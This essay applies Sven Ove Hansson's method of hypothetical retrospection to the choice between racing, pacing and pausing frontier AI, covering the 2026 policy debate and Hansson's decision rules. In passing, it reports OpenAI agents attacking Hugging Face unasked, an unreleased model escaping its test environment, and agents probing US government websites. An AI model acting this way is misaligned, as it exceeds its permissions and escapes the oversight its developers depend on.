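# Racing or Pausing Frontier AI, Judged by Hypothetical Retrospection

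## The choice over the pace of frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Since 2023, people inside and outside these companies have argued over how fast the work should go. Broadly, a company or government has four options. Racing means developing frontier AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals. Continuing means keeping to the prevailing competitive pace, with each company choosing its own safeguards. Pacing means deliberately going slower than one could, without stopping. Pausing means halting frontier development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met.

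Much of the argument consists of forecasts about whether the systems will stay under human control, whether China will catch up, and how many diseases AI will cure and how soon. The decision has to be made before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes on the ethics of risk, proposed a method for deciding without that knowledge, called hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines each way things could turn out and asks, from the standpoint of each outcome, whether the decision was acceptable given what she knew when she made it.

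### Why speed is a safety question

Developers train a frontier system rather than writing out its behaviour as a list of rules. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on a huge range of tasks. The resulting system can write software, do original mathematics and work through a long job on a computer with little supervision (a system doing the last of these is called an agent). But a good score shows only that the system did well on whatever the developers thought to score. When a system acts on aims that its developers did not intend, researchers call this misalignment. Some cases are trivial, but in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The most extreme fear is that AI systems could take control from people altogether.

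Another worry is that AI is helping to build its own successors. Developing a new model involves devising experiments, writing and running code, and interpreting the results, and AI systems can now do much of this work. As they get better at it, the next model arrives sooner and is better still at the same work, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the loop has already started and is the main reason AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Research on controlling AI may speed up too, since the same systems can help with it, but Amodei fears it will not speed up enough.

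In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that once models are more capable than the humans who train them, humans have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. That seems too quick, because people often direct others who are more capable than they are. Still, directing such a system would require oversight methods that work on it, and developing those takes time.

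### From an open letter to a public quarrel

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. In it, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and several well-known AI researchers signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause.

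Amodei still thinks that the idea "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so in his view researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares such research to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is stronger against gaining time for technical research than against gaining time for laws and institutions, which take years to build whatever the models can do. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

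By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown or a pause.

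Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The request was modest enough to attract people who disagree about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the effort will work only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

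In an essay on 12 September, Amodei went beyond the July request and called on companies and governments to slow their improvement of AI's capabilities. His plan begins by placing outside evaluators in each company and ends, if possible, with coordination between governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within twenty-four hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing until at least 2027.

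The rivals agreed that everyone should slow down, but it does not follow that any one of them will. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both also had a financial incentive not to slow down, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay appeared.

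Martin also suggests why the company heads spoke of pacing rather than pausing. People in the industry tend to believe that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible, which would make an indefinite pause impractical. This argument doesn't apply to a pause with an end date, which is what the 2023 letter asked for.

*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (MPR News, 2026) reports how David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, replied to the company heads. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he said, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since a company whose product enabled a truly damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability. Sacks has a point against any company that preaches restraint while it trains its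 next model at full speed. But he does not address the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei had also noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson objected for a different reason, competition with China. Trump called the dire warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and he wanted the companies to lead on safety. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes him opposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" from Congress. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, so Johnson was to some extent answering the 2023 letter. But a slowdown large enough to matter would also shrink the American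 lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei has called this the toughest dilemma in his proposal.

Several commentators in China saw little difference between the two American camps, regarding both as ways to contain China and keep the United States ahead. Qi (2026) collected their views in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American firms had grown nervous as Chinese models improved, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

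Amodei's essay supports part of this reading, since he urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. The reading fits the July statement less well, because the signatories wanted an international effort. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, condemned fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for all parties to develop AI jointly and openly. In the remarks Qi reports, Guo did not say whether China would consider slowing its own AI development.

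### Where matters stand in December 2026

American voters seem more willing to slow down than their government is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said that it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). (Such a question does not tell respondents what a slowdown would cost, so the figure is weak evidence for any particular policy.)

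On 29 September Trump signed a one-page voluntary safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, and reports that Amodei signed but told journalists it was only "a start".

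The accord had no dates, but the companies set some in the first week of December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and nothing on the list concerns how fast a company may develop its models.

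The government has some say over releases. In June Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before they release them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). This check can delay a product, but it does not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what raises the worry about recursive self-improvement.

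Congress has passed none of the many proposals before it. The most drastic is a bill introduced on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

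Three less sweeping bills were on the table by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that they differ in how much else they require:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
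- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let a federal body impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to tackle pacing directly, which is fair if one excludes the blunter measure that Sanders and Casar proposed ten weeks earlier. The Act's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

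Although Anthropic has called for limits, it also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which may help the stronger bills, though Trump could still veto them. As of 6 December 2026, the debate has produced no binding limit on the pace of frontier development.

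### A choice that its maker could defend

At its simplest, the question is which choice a person could still defend if its worst possible outcome happened. People ask this in ordinary life, and it can lead them to reject the choice that will probably turn out best.

Suppose a woman is cooking for a friend who has a severe nut allergy. She has a jar of home-made sauce from a neighbour, and the only other food in the house is plain pasta. She is fairly sure that the sauce contains no nuts, but she cannot reach the neighbour to check. The sauce will probably turn out to be the better choice, since perhaps nineteen times out of twenty the friend will eat well and come to no harm. But to judge whether she could defend serving it, she has to imagine looking back from the ambulance, knowing that she was aware of the allergy and uncertain about the sauce, and took the risk only for a better dinner.

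The pasta is different. She could defend it even if she learnt the next day that the sauce had been harmless. She could defend it, too, if the pasta itself made her friend ill because the factory had let nut flour into a packet with a nut-free label. That outcome would be just as terrible, but she had no reason to expect it. (Weighing each outcome by its probability would also rule out the sauce, so the example separates the question of defence only from a bet on the likeliest result.)

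No choice about the pace of frontier AI is safe. Racing could end with AI systems out of human control. Slowing down could leave an authoritarian rival in front, and a pause could delay medical advances that would have saved lives. People have already pointed out these dangers, so a decision-maker who met one of them could not excuse her choice by saying that nobody had warned her.

Hansson did not write about whether to race or pause frontier AI, and no published work appears to apply his method to that choice. Any verdict therefore has to rest on the argument given for it, not on his authority.

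## How hypothetical retrospection works

When a factory burns down, its owner usually admits that they should have done more to prevent the fire, or blames somebody else. Owners seldom say that the fire was an acceptable part of a policy that does more good than harm on average. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) takes this as a sign that the standard way of deciding about risks is missing something.

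The standard way to choose between options with uncertain outcomes is to maximise expected utility. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and recommends the option with the highest total. If every death counts equally, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is as bad as killing one person for certain.

Hansson objects to this calculation partly because it rules out attitudes that seem reasonable. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) compares a 1-in-1,000 risk that one person will die with a 1-in-100,000 risk that fifty people will. The second risk carries half as many expected deaths, so it counts as the better option, and anyone who cares more about avoiding large disasters counts as mistaken. The calculation also ignores fairness. Exposing one person to a 90% risk of death comes out better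 than exposing a hundred people to a 1% risk each, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than one.

The rest of Hansson's complaint is that hardly anyone appeals to the expected utility calculation after an accident, even if it looked sensible beforehand. Accident investigation boards have instructions to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repetition, not whether the accident was defensible as part of a good bet. Hansson concludes that maximising expected utility is not a stable strategy, because people abandon its reasoning when they most need it.

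This observation is fairly weak evidence that the calculation gives wrong answers. A company facing lawsuits has its own reasons for not calling the deaths an acceptable tradeoff, and an investigation board exists to prevent the next accident. But the observation does suggest that people want a justification they could give to those a decision harmed, and a good average outcome does not provide one.

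Hansson argues that moral philosophers hadn't already provided this because of a division of labour. Moral theorists mostly discuss cases in which everyone knows what each act will lead to, and they leave uncertainty to decision theorists, who treat it as a question of rationality alone. This leaves out the moral character of taking a risk. The encyclopedia entry compares throwing a brick down on somebody from a high building with throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below. Both acts are wrong, but they differ in more than the probability of a death.

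Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, also reject the division of labour, but they doubt that the criticism damages every theory. On a classical hedonist view, for instance, the right act is the one that actually produces the most wellbeing, so uncertainty is only a practical obstacle to finding it. They add that counting expected harms may work well enough when it doesn't matter who consented to a risk. Consent does matter in the choice over frontier AI, because most of the people exposed to the danger have no say in it.

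### Searching for the future that is hardest to defend

Hypothetical retrospection extends an ordinary kind of reasoning that Hansson calls the foresight argument. For example, a person who is tempted to drink too much thinks of the next morning and stops. This works easily when the consequences are predictable. When they are uncertain, the decision-maker has to look back from several possible futures.

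The decision-maker first lists her options. For each option, she imagines the different ways events could unfold after she chooses it (Hansson calls an option an "alternative" and a future a "branch"). She follows each future only up to a particular moment, which serves as a viewpoint from which she can judge her decision.

The decision-maker can't examine every possible future, so she needs a rule for choosing which ones to consider. Hansson's rule is to find, for each option, the future in which choosing it would be hardest to defend. He calls this approach refutationist, and it resembles the way a scientist tests a hypothesis by looking for the observation most likely to refute it.

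The future that is hardest to defend need not be the one with the worst outcome, as the contaminated pasta in the nut-allergy example showed. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) says that the search should look for developments that are both probable and hard to defend. It also reports that Hansson lets the decision-maker treat her own later choices as uncertain, which stops her from defending a risky plan by assuming she will have the discipline to abandon it in time.

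Hansson thinks there is a natural limit to how far ahead the decision-maker needs to look. The further ahead she looks, the less certain it is what her choice will have led to, and the less the futures following different options will tend to differ in value. This is plausible for a decision about a factory. It is less plausible when one option leads to an irreversible loss, because the options would differ just as much after a thousand years. Even then, she would hardly need to look that far ahead to see the objection to that option.

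A future may also contain nobody able to look back. In a footnote, Hansson allows an imaginary judge with the decision-maker's moral standards to take her place. The footnote is a technicality for most decisions about risk, but it matters for AI because one of the futures people fear is human extinction.

The viewpoints also have to be equally informative. Hansson imagines a choice between receiving 10,000 euros in a month and receiving a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 30,000 euros in a year. Someone who looks back after one month compares money in the bank with a ticket whose result is still unknown. She should look back after a year, when she knows how both choices turned out. Hansson compares looking back after one month to judging two opera performances from a sound recording of one and a silent film of the other.

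From the viewpoint she has picked, the decision-maker judges everything that has happened since the decision, not only the final state. Suppose a chemical company lies to its inspectors for ten years and never has an accident. If she looked only at the final state, she would find nothing wrong, but the lies are part of the future the company chose. Kolker and colleagues stress that Hansson's broad notion of consequences includes intentions and who did what to whom. A person who cares about duties can therefore use the method as readily as one who cares only about welfare.

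Finally, she judges each option against the others that were open to her. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with an example of Hansson's in which a person may either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she ends up with nothing, yet she can defend the toss because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has to explain why she passed up that chance. Nothing is wrong with the apple in itself; it is a poor choice only because the coin was available. (She also doesn't need to work out how many apples a holiday is worth, as she would to calculate an expected utility.)

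### Past information and present values

Two restrictions keep the exercise from turning into ordinary hindsight. The first, the information constraint, is that although the decision-maker imagines knowing how things turned out, she may judge her decision only by what she knew, or had good reason to believe, when she made it. In Hansson's wording, she must argue from "Given what I then knew" and never from "Given what I now know".

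Under this constraint, a decision can be defensible even if its maker later regrets it. Hansson describes someone who declines to invest her savings in a high-risk company. Six months later the company has boomed and its shareholders are rich. She may well regret missing out and still recognise that declining was right, given what she knew. Trying to avoid all regret would have ruled out both options, because she would have regretted investing if the company had failed. In hypothetical retrospection, regret counts only if she also thinks she had a good reason at the time to choose differently.

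A decision can also be indefensible without anybody regretting it. The encyclopedia entry describes a bridge that must carry one very heavy transport and has a 50% risk of collapsing unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the transport gets across safely. If decisions were judged only by their actual results, the decision not to reinforce the bridge would have been right. Under hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker must also defend it from the perspective of the future in which the bridge collapsed, where she cannot use the safe crossing as a defense.

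People sometimes apply the information constraint when they judge public decisions after the event. *EU's Ordering of COVID-19 Vaccine Doses* argues that the European Union should have made different purchases in the pandemic given the information it had, which other countries were also using to decide their orders. The criticism does not depend on the shortage that followed. The paper also counts information as available if a decision-maker could have obtained it with reasonable effort. Hansson's phrase "justified in believing" leaves room for including such information, and the method would be too lenient without it, because the man with the brick could defend himself by saying that he had not looked.

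The other restriction is that the decision-maker judges by the moral values she holds while deliberating, even if she expects them to change. Hansson's reason is that only her present values bind her now. Without this restriction, an official could excuse a cruel policy by predicting that he would grow used to it. Hansson admits that judging as one's future self with one's present values is philosophically awkward, but he expects little trouble in practice because people find it hard to reason from values they do not hold.

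### The fire alarm and the sprinklers

Hansson's main example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. When he moves out, the alarm has never gone off. Looking back, he can still say he was right to buy it, because when he decided, he had to consider possible futures in which a fire broke out and the alarm saved lives.

Suppose the building does catch fire. The owner may wish he had installed a sprinkler system, which would have been highly effective but much more expensive. Hansson thinks he may still be able to defend having bought only the alarm, because a future without a fire was much more probable, and in that future the cost of the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible.

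In both cases the owner defends his decision in one future by pointing to another. As Hansson puts it, "In each branch we can refer to all the others." This allows a single decision to be defensible from many viewpoints. If the owner could mention only what actually happened, he would have wasted his money in the future without a fire and been negligent in the future with one.

The improbability of a bad outcome does not excuse every decision. Hansson does not discuss an owner who installed no alarm at all, but after a fatal fire that owner too could point out that a fire had been improbable. He would still have to explain why the price of an alarm mattered more than a small chance of people burning to death, and if he could easily have afforded one, he would have no good answer. He can draw arguments from the other possible futures, but he still has to weigh them morally.

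### The decision rule and the fallback rule

The basic decision rule is to choose an option that is defensible from every future viewpoint it could lead to. If several options pass, the decision-maker may choose any of them, even if some are morally better than others.

Hansson puts the rule in symbols in a footnote. Let A be the set of options and V the set of viewpoints. The value f(a,v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements, as seen from viewpoint v, and is zero if the option violates none. For each option, only viewpoints in futures that follow from choosing it count. An option passes the basic rule if f(a,v) = 0 at all of them.

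Sometimes no option passes. Hansson expects this mainly in decisions with high stakes and much conflict. After a serious accident that everyone had thought very improbable, people almost always learn something, and they can rarely say that nobody should have done anything differently. Yet the precautions that would have satisfied them might have been so costly as to be indefensible in the far more probable futures without an accident. The decision-maker can foresee all this, so she knows in advance that every option has a future in which she could not fully defend it. This is a moral dilemma in Hansson's sense:

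For every a in A, there is some v in V such that f(a,v) > 0.

In a dilemma she should come as close to the ideal as she can. She finds the highest value of f for each option, and chooses the option for which that highest value is lowest. In symbols, she chooses an option a such that:

maxᵥ f(a,v) ≤ maxᵥ f(a′,v) for every a′ in A.

An invented case shows how this fallback rule works. A clinic has many patients who cannot walk, and any money it spends on fire safety comes out of its treatment budget. It can buy an alarm, install sprinklers throughout the building, or install them only in the ward for the most helpless patients. Suppose the managers judge the options as follows.

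| Option | f after a fire | f if there is no fire | Highest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sprinklers in the whole building | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sprinklers in one ward | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No option has zeros in both columns, so this is a dilemma. After a fire, the managers could not defend having bought only an alarm for patients unable to leave their beds. Without a fire, they could not defend having covered the whole building while other patients went without treatment. Under the fallback rule they should protect the one ward, because its highest value, 2, is the lowest of the three. That is the only option open to some criticism whether or not there is a fire, but the rule favours being slightly wrong in both cases over being blameless in one and badly wrong in the other.

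The numbers look more precise than they are. Hansson offers no scale for f and calls his own formula "somewhat overexact". But the managers only have to rank the violations by seriousness, and replacing the 6 in the table with 600 would not change the choice. They do have to compare quite different kinds of violations, such as leaving people exposed to a fire and denying people treatment, and the formula can't resolve disagreements about that ranking.

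The fallback rule resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but unlike maximin it takes probabilities into account. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people would use maximin if they had to choose a social order without knowing what position they would occupy in it or how probable each position was. Probabilities enter Hansson's rule through f, because whether a choice violated moral requirements depends partly on how probable the person choosing had reason to think the danger was.

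The factory owner's choice shows how maximin and Hansson's rule differ. Suppose a burnt factory would be worse for him than losing his other investments. Under maximin he must buy the sprinklers, however improbable a fire is, because they give him the least bad worst outcome. Under Hansson's rule he can buy only the alarm, because f(alarm, fire) may be zero if a fire was improbable enough, even though the fire itself is a disaster. Now suppose buildings of this type catch fire every few years. A fire would do no more damage than before, so maximin still requires the sprinklers. But the owner would find it much harder to defend having bought only the alarm, so f(alarm, fire) would rise, and Hansson's rule might now require the sprinklers too.

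Hansson does not say how much a low probability should reduce f. Two people could agree that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and still disagree on whether someone who risked it had an adequate defence. The method would only show them where they disagree.

Kolker and colleagues, who turned hypothetical retrospection into a computer program, summarise Hansson's fallback rule differently from his 2007 paper. In their summary, if no option is acceptable in all its futures, one should choose whichever is most acceptable in its most probable futures. The two versions can conflict. If a fire at the clinic is improbable, managers following the summary would look mainly at the column without a fire, where buying only an alarm scores zero, and they would choose the alarm. The 2007 rule seems closer to the purpose of the exercise, which was to find decisions that people could stand by after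 a serious accident, because serious accidents usually happen in improbable futures. It also already takes probability into account, when the managers decide on the values of f.

### Probability and moral leeway

The decision-maker can therefore use probabilities as arguments without using them as weights in a sum. If a precaution would help in only one future, a high probability of that future is a reason to take the precaution, and a low probability is a reason not to. The decision-maker doesn't need exact numbers for this, and can often just say that one development is more plausible than another.

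Hansson accepts that expected values are sometimes decisive. He imagines a country that can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance largely evens out over so many separate accidents, so a government that leaves belts optional can be nearly sure that it will look back on about a hundred additional deaths a year. If its aim was to reduce traffic deaths, it will have no good defense of that choice. He adds that this argument does not apply to unique or very rare events. A loss of human control over AI would be such an event, so nobody could defend having risked it by saying that the gains and losses would even out over many repetitions.

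Hansson argues that uncertainty generally widens the range of morally permissible acts. He calls this effect uncertainty transduction, because uncertainty about facts carries over into morality. A man buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday will probably feel obliged to choose the play he knows she would prefer. If he has only a vague idea of her preferences, he may feel free to choose the play he would like to see himself.

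In a more serious example, a doctor can prescribe either of two drugs. An expert committee's best estimates are that drug A has a 70% chance of curing her patient and drug B has an 80% chance, with no other difference between them. If these estimates are well founded and fit the patient, there is a good case that she must prescribe B. If they are uncertain, she has much more freedom to choose.

Hansson leaves his readers to put this in terms of hypothetical retrospection. Suppose that the doctor prescribes A and the patient is not cured. If the estimates were solid, she has to tell him that she knowingly gave him the drug with the lower chance of curing him and gained nothing by it, so A is indefensible from that viewpoint. If instead the estimates came from a few small trials on much younger patients, she can say that she had no firm reason to think B better for him. She could defend B in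 both situations, even if it failed. Hansson holds that uncertainty weakens an argument from probability even when it gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate, so the result does not depend on suspecting that the committee overrated B. He points out that the same idea underlies an influential defence of clinical trials, which is that doctors may assign patients to treatments at random because nobody yet knows which treatment is best.

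The principle could be abused, because a person who wants to do something dangerous can always find experts who disagree, then claim that their disagreement leaves her free to do it. Hansson offers the principle only as a general tendency and says that uncertainty can have other moral effects. His examples are also mild. The doctor is choosing between two treatments that could both help her patient, and she has no safer third option. Doubt about the exact odds seems a much poorer excuse when one option exposes other people to a catastrophe and another doesn't, especially if the person choosing could have reduced the doubt by waiting.

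### What the exercise adds

Hansson argues that imagining oneself in a particular future makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and that this can change its result, even though the decision-maker still judges with the information and values she had at the start. Many severe accidents follow from careless acts that look indefensible as soon as the accident has happened. He thinks people could avoid some of these acts if they imagined the accident first. He suggests a simplified version for risk managers, "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens", which he thinks may often guide them better than a cost-benefit analysis.

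The concreteness matters morally because it brings the people back in. In a sum of risks and benefits it makes no difference who suffers the harm and who enjoys the gain. In an imagined future, particular people have put other people in danger, perhaps for their own profit, and the decision-maker has to face them. (Hansson also defends a presumptive right not to have others expose one to risk, but the procedure can be used without it.)

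He does not offer the method as a complete moral theory. It corresponds to the imagined situation in Rawls's theory in which people reason about justice, not to the principles they arrive at. So two people with different values can both follow the procedure correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

Hansson leaves open whether hypothetical retrospection can bring people who disagree closer together, and says that there is no empirical data from applications of the method. He is mildly hopeful, because after real accidents people mostly argue about who should have acted, and much less about what that person should have done. But this agreement may come partly from knowing what happened, which the information constraint excludes. For example, it is easy to agree that a building needed sprinklers after it has burnt down.

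*Beyond Individual Fault*, which proposes a framework for assessing malpractice claims in obstetrics, cites experimental and legal evidence that knowing about a bad outcome can change how people judge the clinical decisions before it. The paper proposes reconstructing what the doctors knew, and what alternatives they had, before considering whether anyone was at fault. Anyone using Hansson's method could take the same precaution by writing down what she knows, and how confident she is, before she imagines disasters.

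People may also judge their own decisions too leniently. In a premortem, participants imagine that a plan has failed and list the reasons. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) describes a series of studies in which the exercise reduced overconfidence but also led participants to blame their imagined failures on bad luck or the weather instead of their own skill and effort. A premortem differs somewhat from hypothetical retrospection, because participants explain a failure without asking whether they could justify the decision behind it. Still, a factory owner who imagined a fire and immediately blamed lightning would find his decision too easy to defend.

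## Which options, which futures, and who is choosing

Hansson's factory owner knows what he can buy and roughly what could happen to his building. People arguing about frontier AI often don't agree on what the options are or what could follow from them. One person calling for a pause may want a single company to stop training for a few weeks, while another may want a worldwide ban lasting decades. To judge either proposal by hypothetical retrospection, one has to know exactly what the option is, who could choose it, and which futures might follow.

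### From racing to pausing

A company that races to stay ahead of its rivals may still test its models, but it drops any precaution that would let a rival overtake it. The White House accord of September 2026 is an example of continuing at the competitive pace. Basu summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would probably reject the distinction between racing and keeping up, because he describes the status quo as "an outright race" for market share and investors' money. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a company would do if its rivals slowed down. A racing company would try to extend its lead, while one that was only keeping up would slow down too. As long as nobody slows down, the two look much the same from outside.

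*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. For example, companies might cap the computing power they use for research. The definition doesn't specify how much slower they must go, so it covers anything from a token slowdown to a near halt. Amodei has in mind a rate at which progress "will still seem fast".

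During a pause in frontier development, people can usually keep using existing models. A pause is unilateral if one company or country stops alone, and coordinated if rivals stop together. It is fixed-term if it has an end date, conditional if it lasts until certain conditions are met, and indefinite if it has neither. The 2023 open letter called for a coordinated, fixed-term pause.

OpenAI has paused alone twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company halted frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and moved resources to safety work. In September it halted training again, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we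 are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again. These were conditional pauses, but OpenAI set the condition and decided when it had met it. Repeated pauses of a few weeks are also hard to distinguish from pacing.

### Proposals for a global ban

The most drastic proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced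 in Congress goes further in this respect, because it would ban superintelligence permanently.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. They disagree about whether this amounts to a ban. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

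Both descriptions fit, because the signatories want a ban and also name the conditions for lifting it. But the statement leaves open how far companies may go before the ban applies. Nobody knows how close a company can come to building superintelligence without building it. A company could endorse the statement and still race towards that threshold.

Anyone drafting a treaty has to decide where development must stop. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly modelled on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It uses the number of arithmetic operations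 in a training run as a rough guide to how capable the model will be. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the upper limit, so the ban would have prevented companies from training a new model with as much computation as some already in use in 2025. They could still develop narrow systems, such as self-driving cars.

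A cap on the size of training runs would not be enough by itself for long, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run in five years could match one that would need 243 times as many operations today (3⁵ = 243). They would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. They would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

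The halt would last until, for instance, researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on which methods work. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades, though they concede that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They propose a coordinated, conditional pause, which would in practice become indefinite if nobody could meet the conditions.

In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This plan is somewhat suspect under hypothetical retrospection, because the decision-maker can't take her own later choices for granted. If she races now and means to pause later, she also has to imagine a future in which she never paused. She might never pause because, according to Scher and colleagues, nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will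 develop dangerous capabilities.

### What each decision-maker can choose

Hansson's decision-maker begins by listing the options open to her. A global pause is not on any company's list, just as a skipper worried about overfishing can keep his own boat in port but can't close the fishery. A company considering a pause therefore has to imagine what will happen if it stops while others continue. It can also ask the government to impose a wider pause, and if AI development goes badly, it will have to consider whether it asked hard enough.

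If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would keep going in most of the futures it would have to examine, perhaps less carefully. It therefore has to ask whether its own participation makes things better or worse, which is a different question from whether the world should stop. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has justified taking part by saying that superintelligence would arrive even without him. If he is right, his company's withdrawal might not prevent a disaster. But he would still have to defend helping to cause one, because under Hansson's method it also matters who did what to whom.

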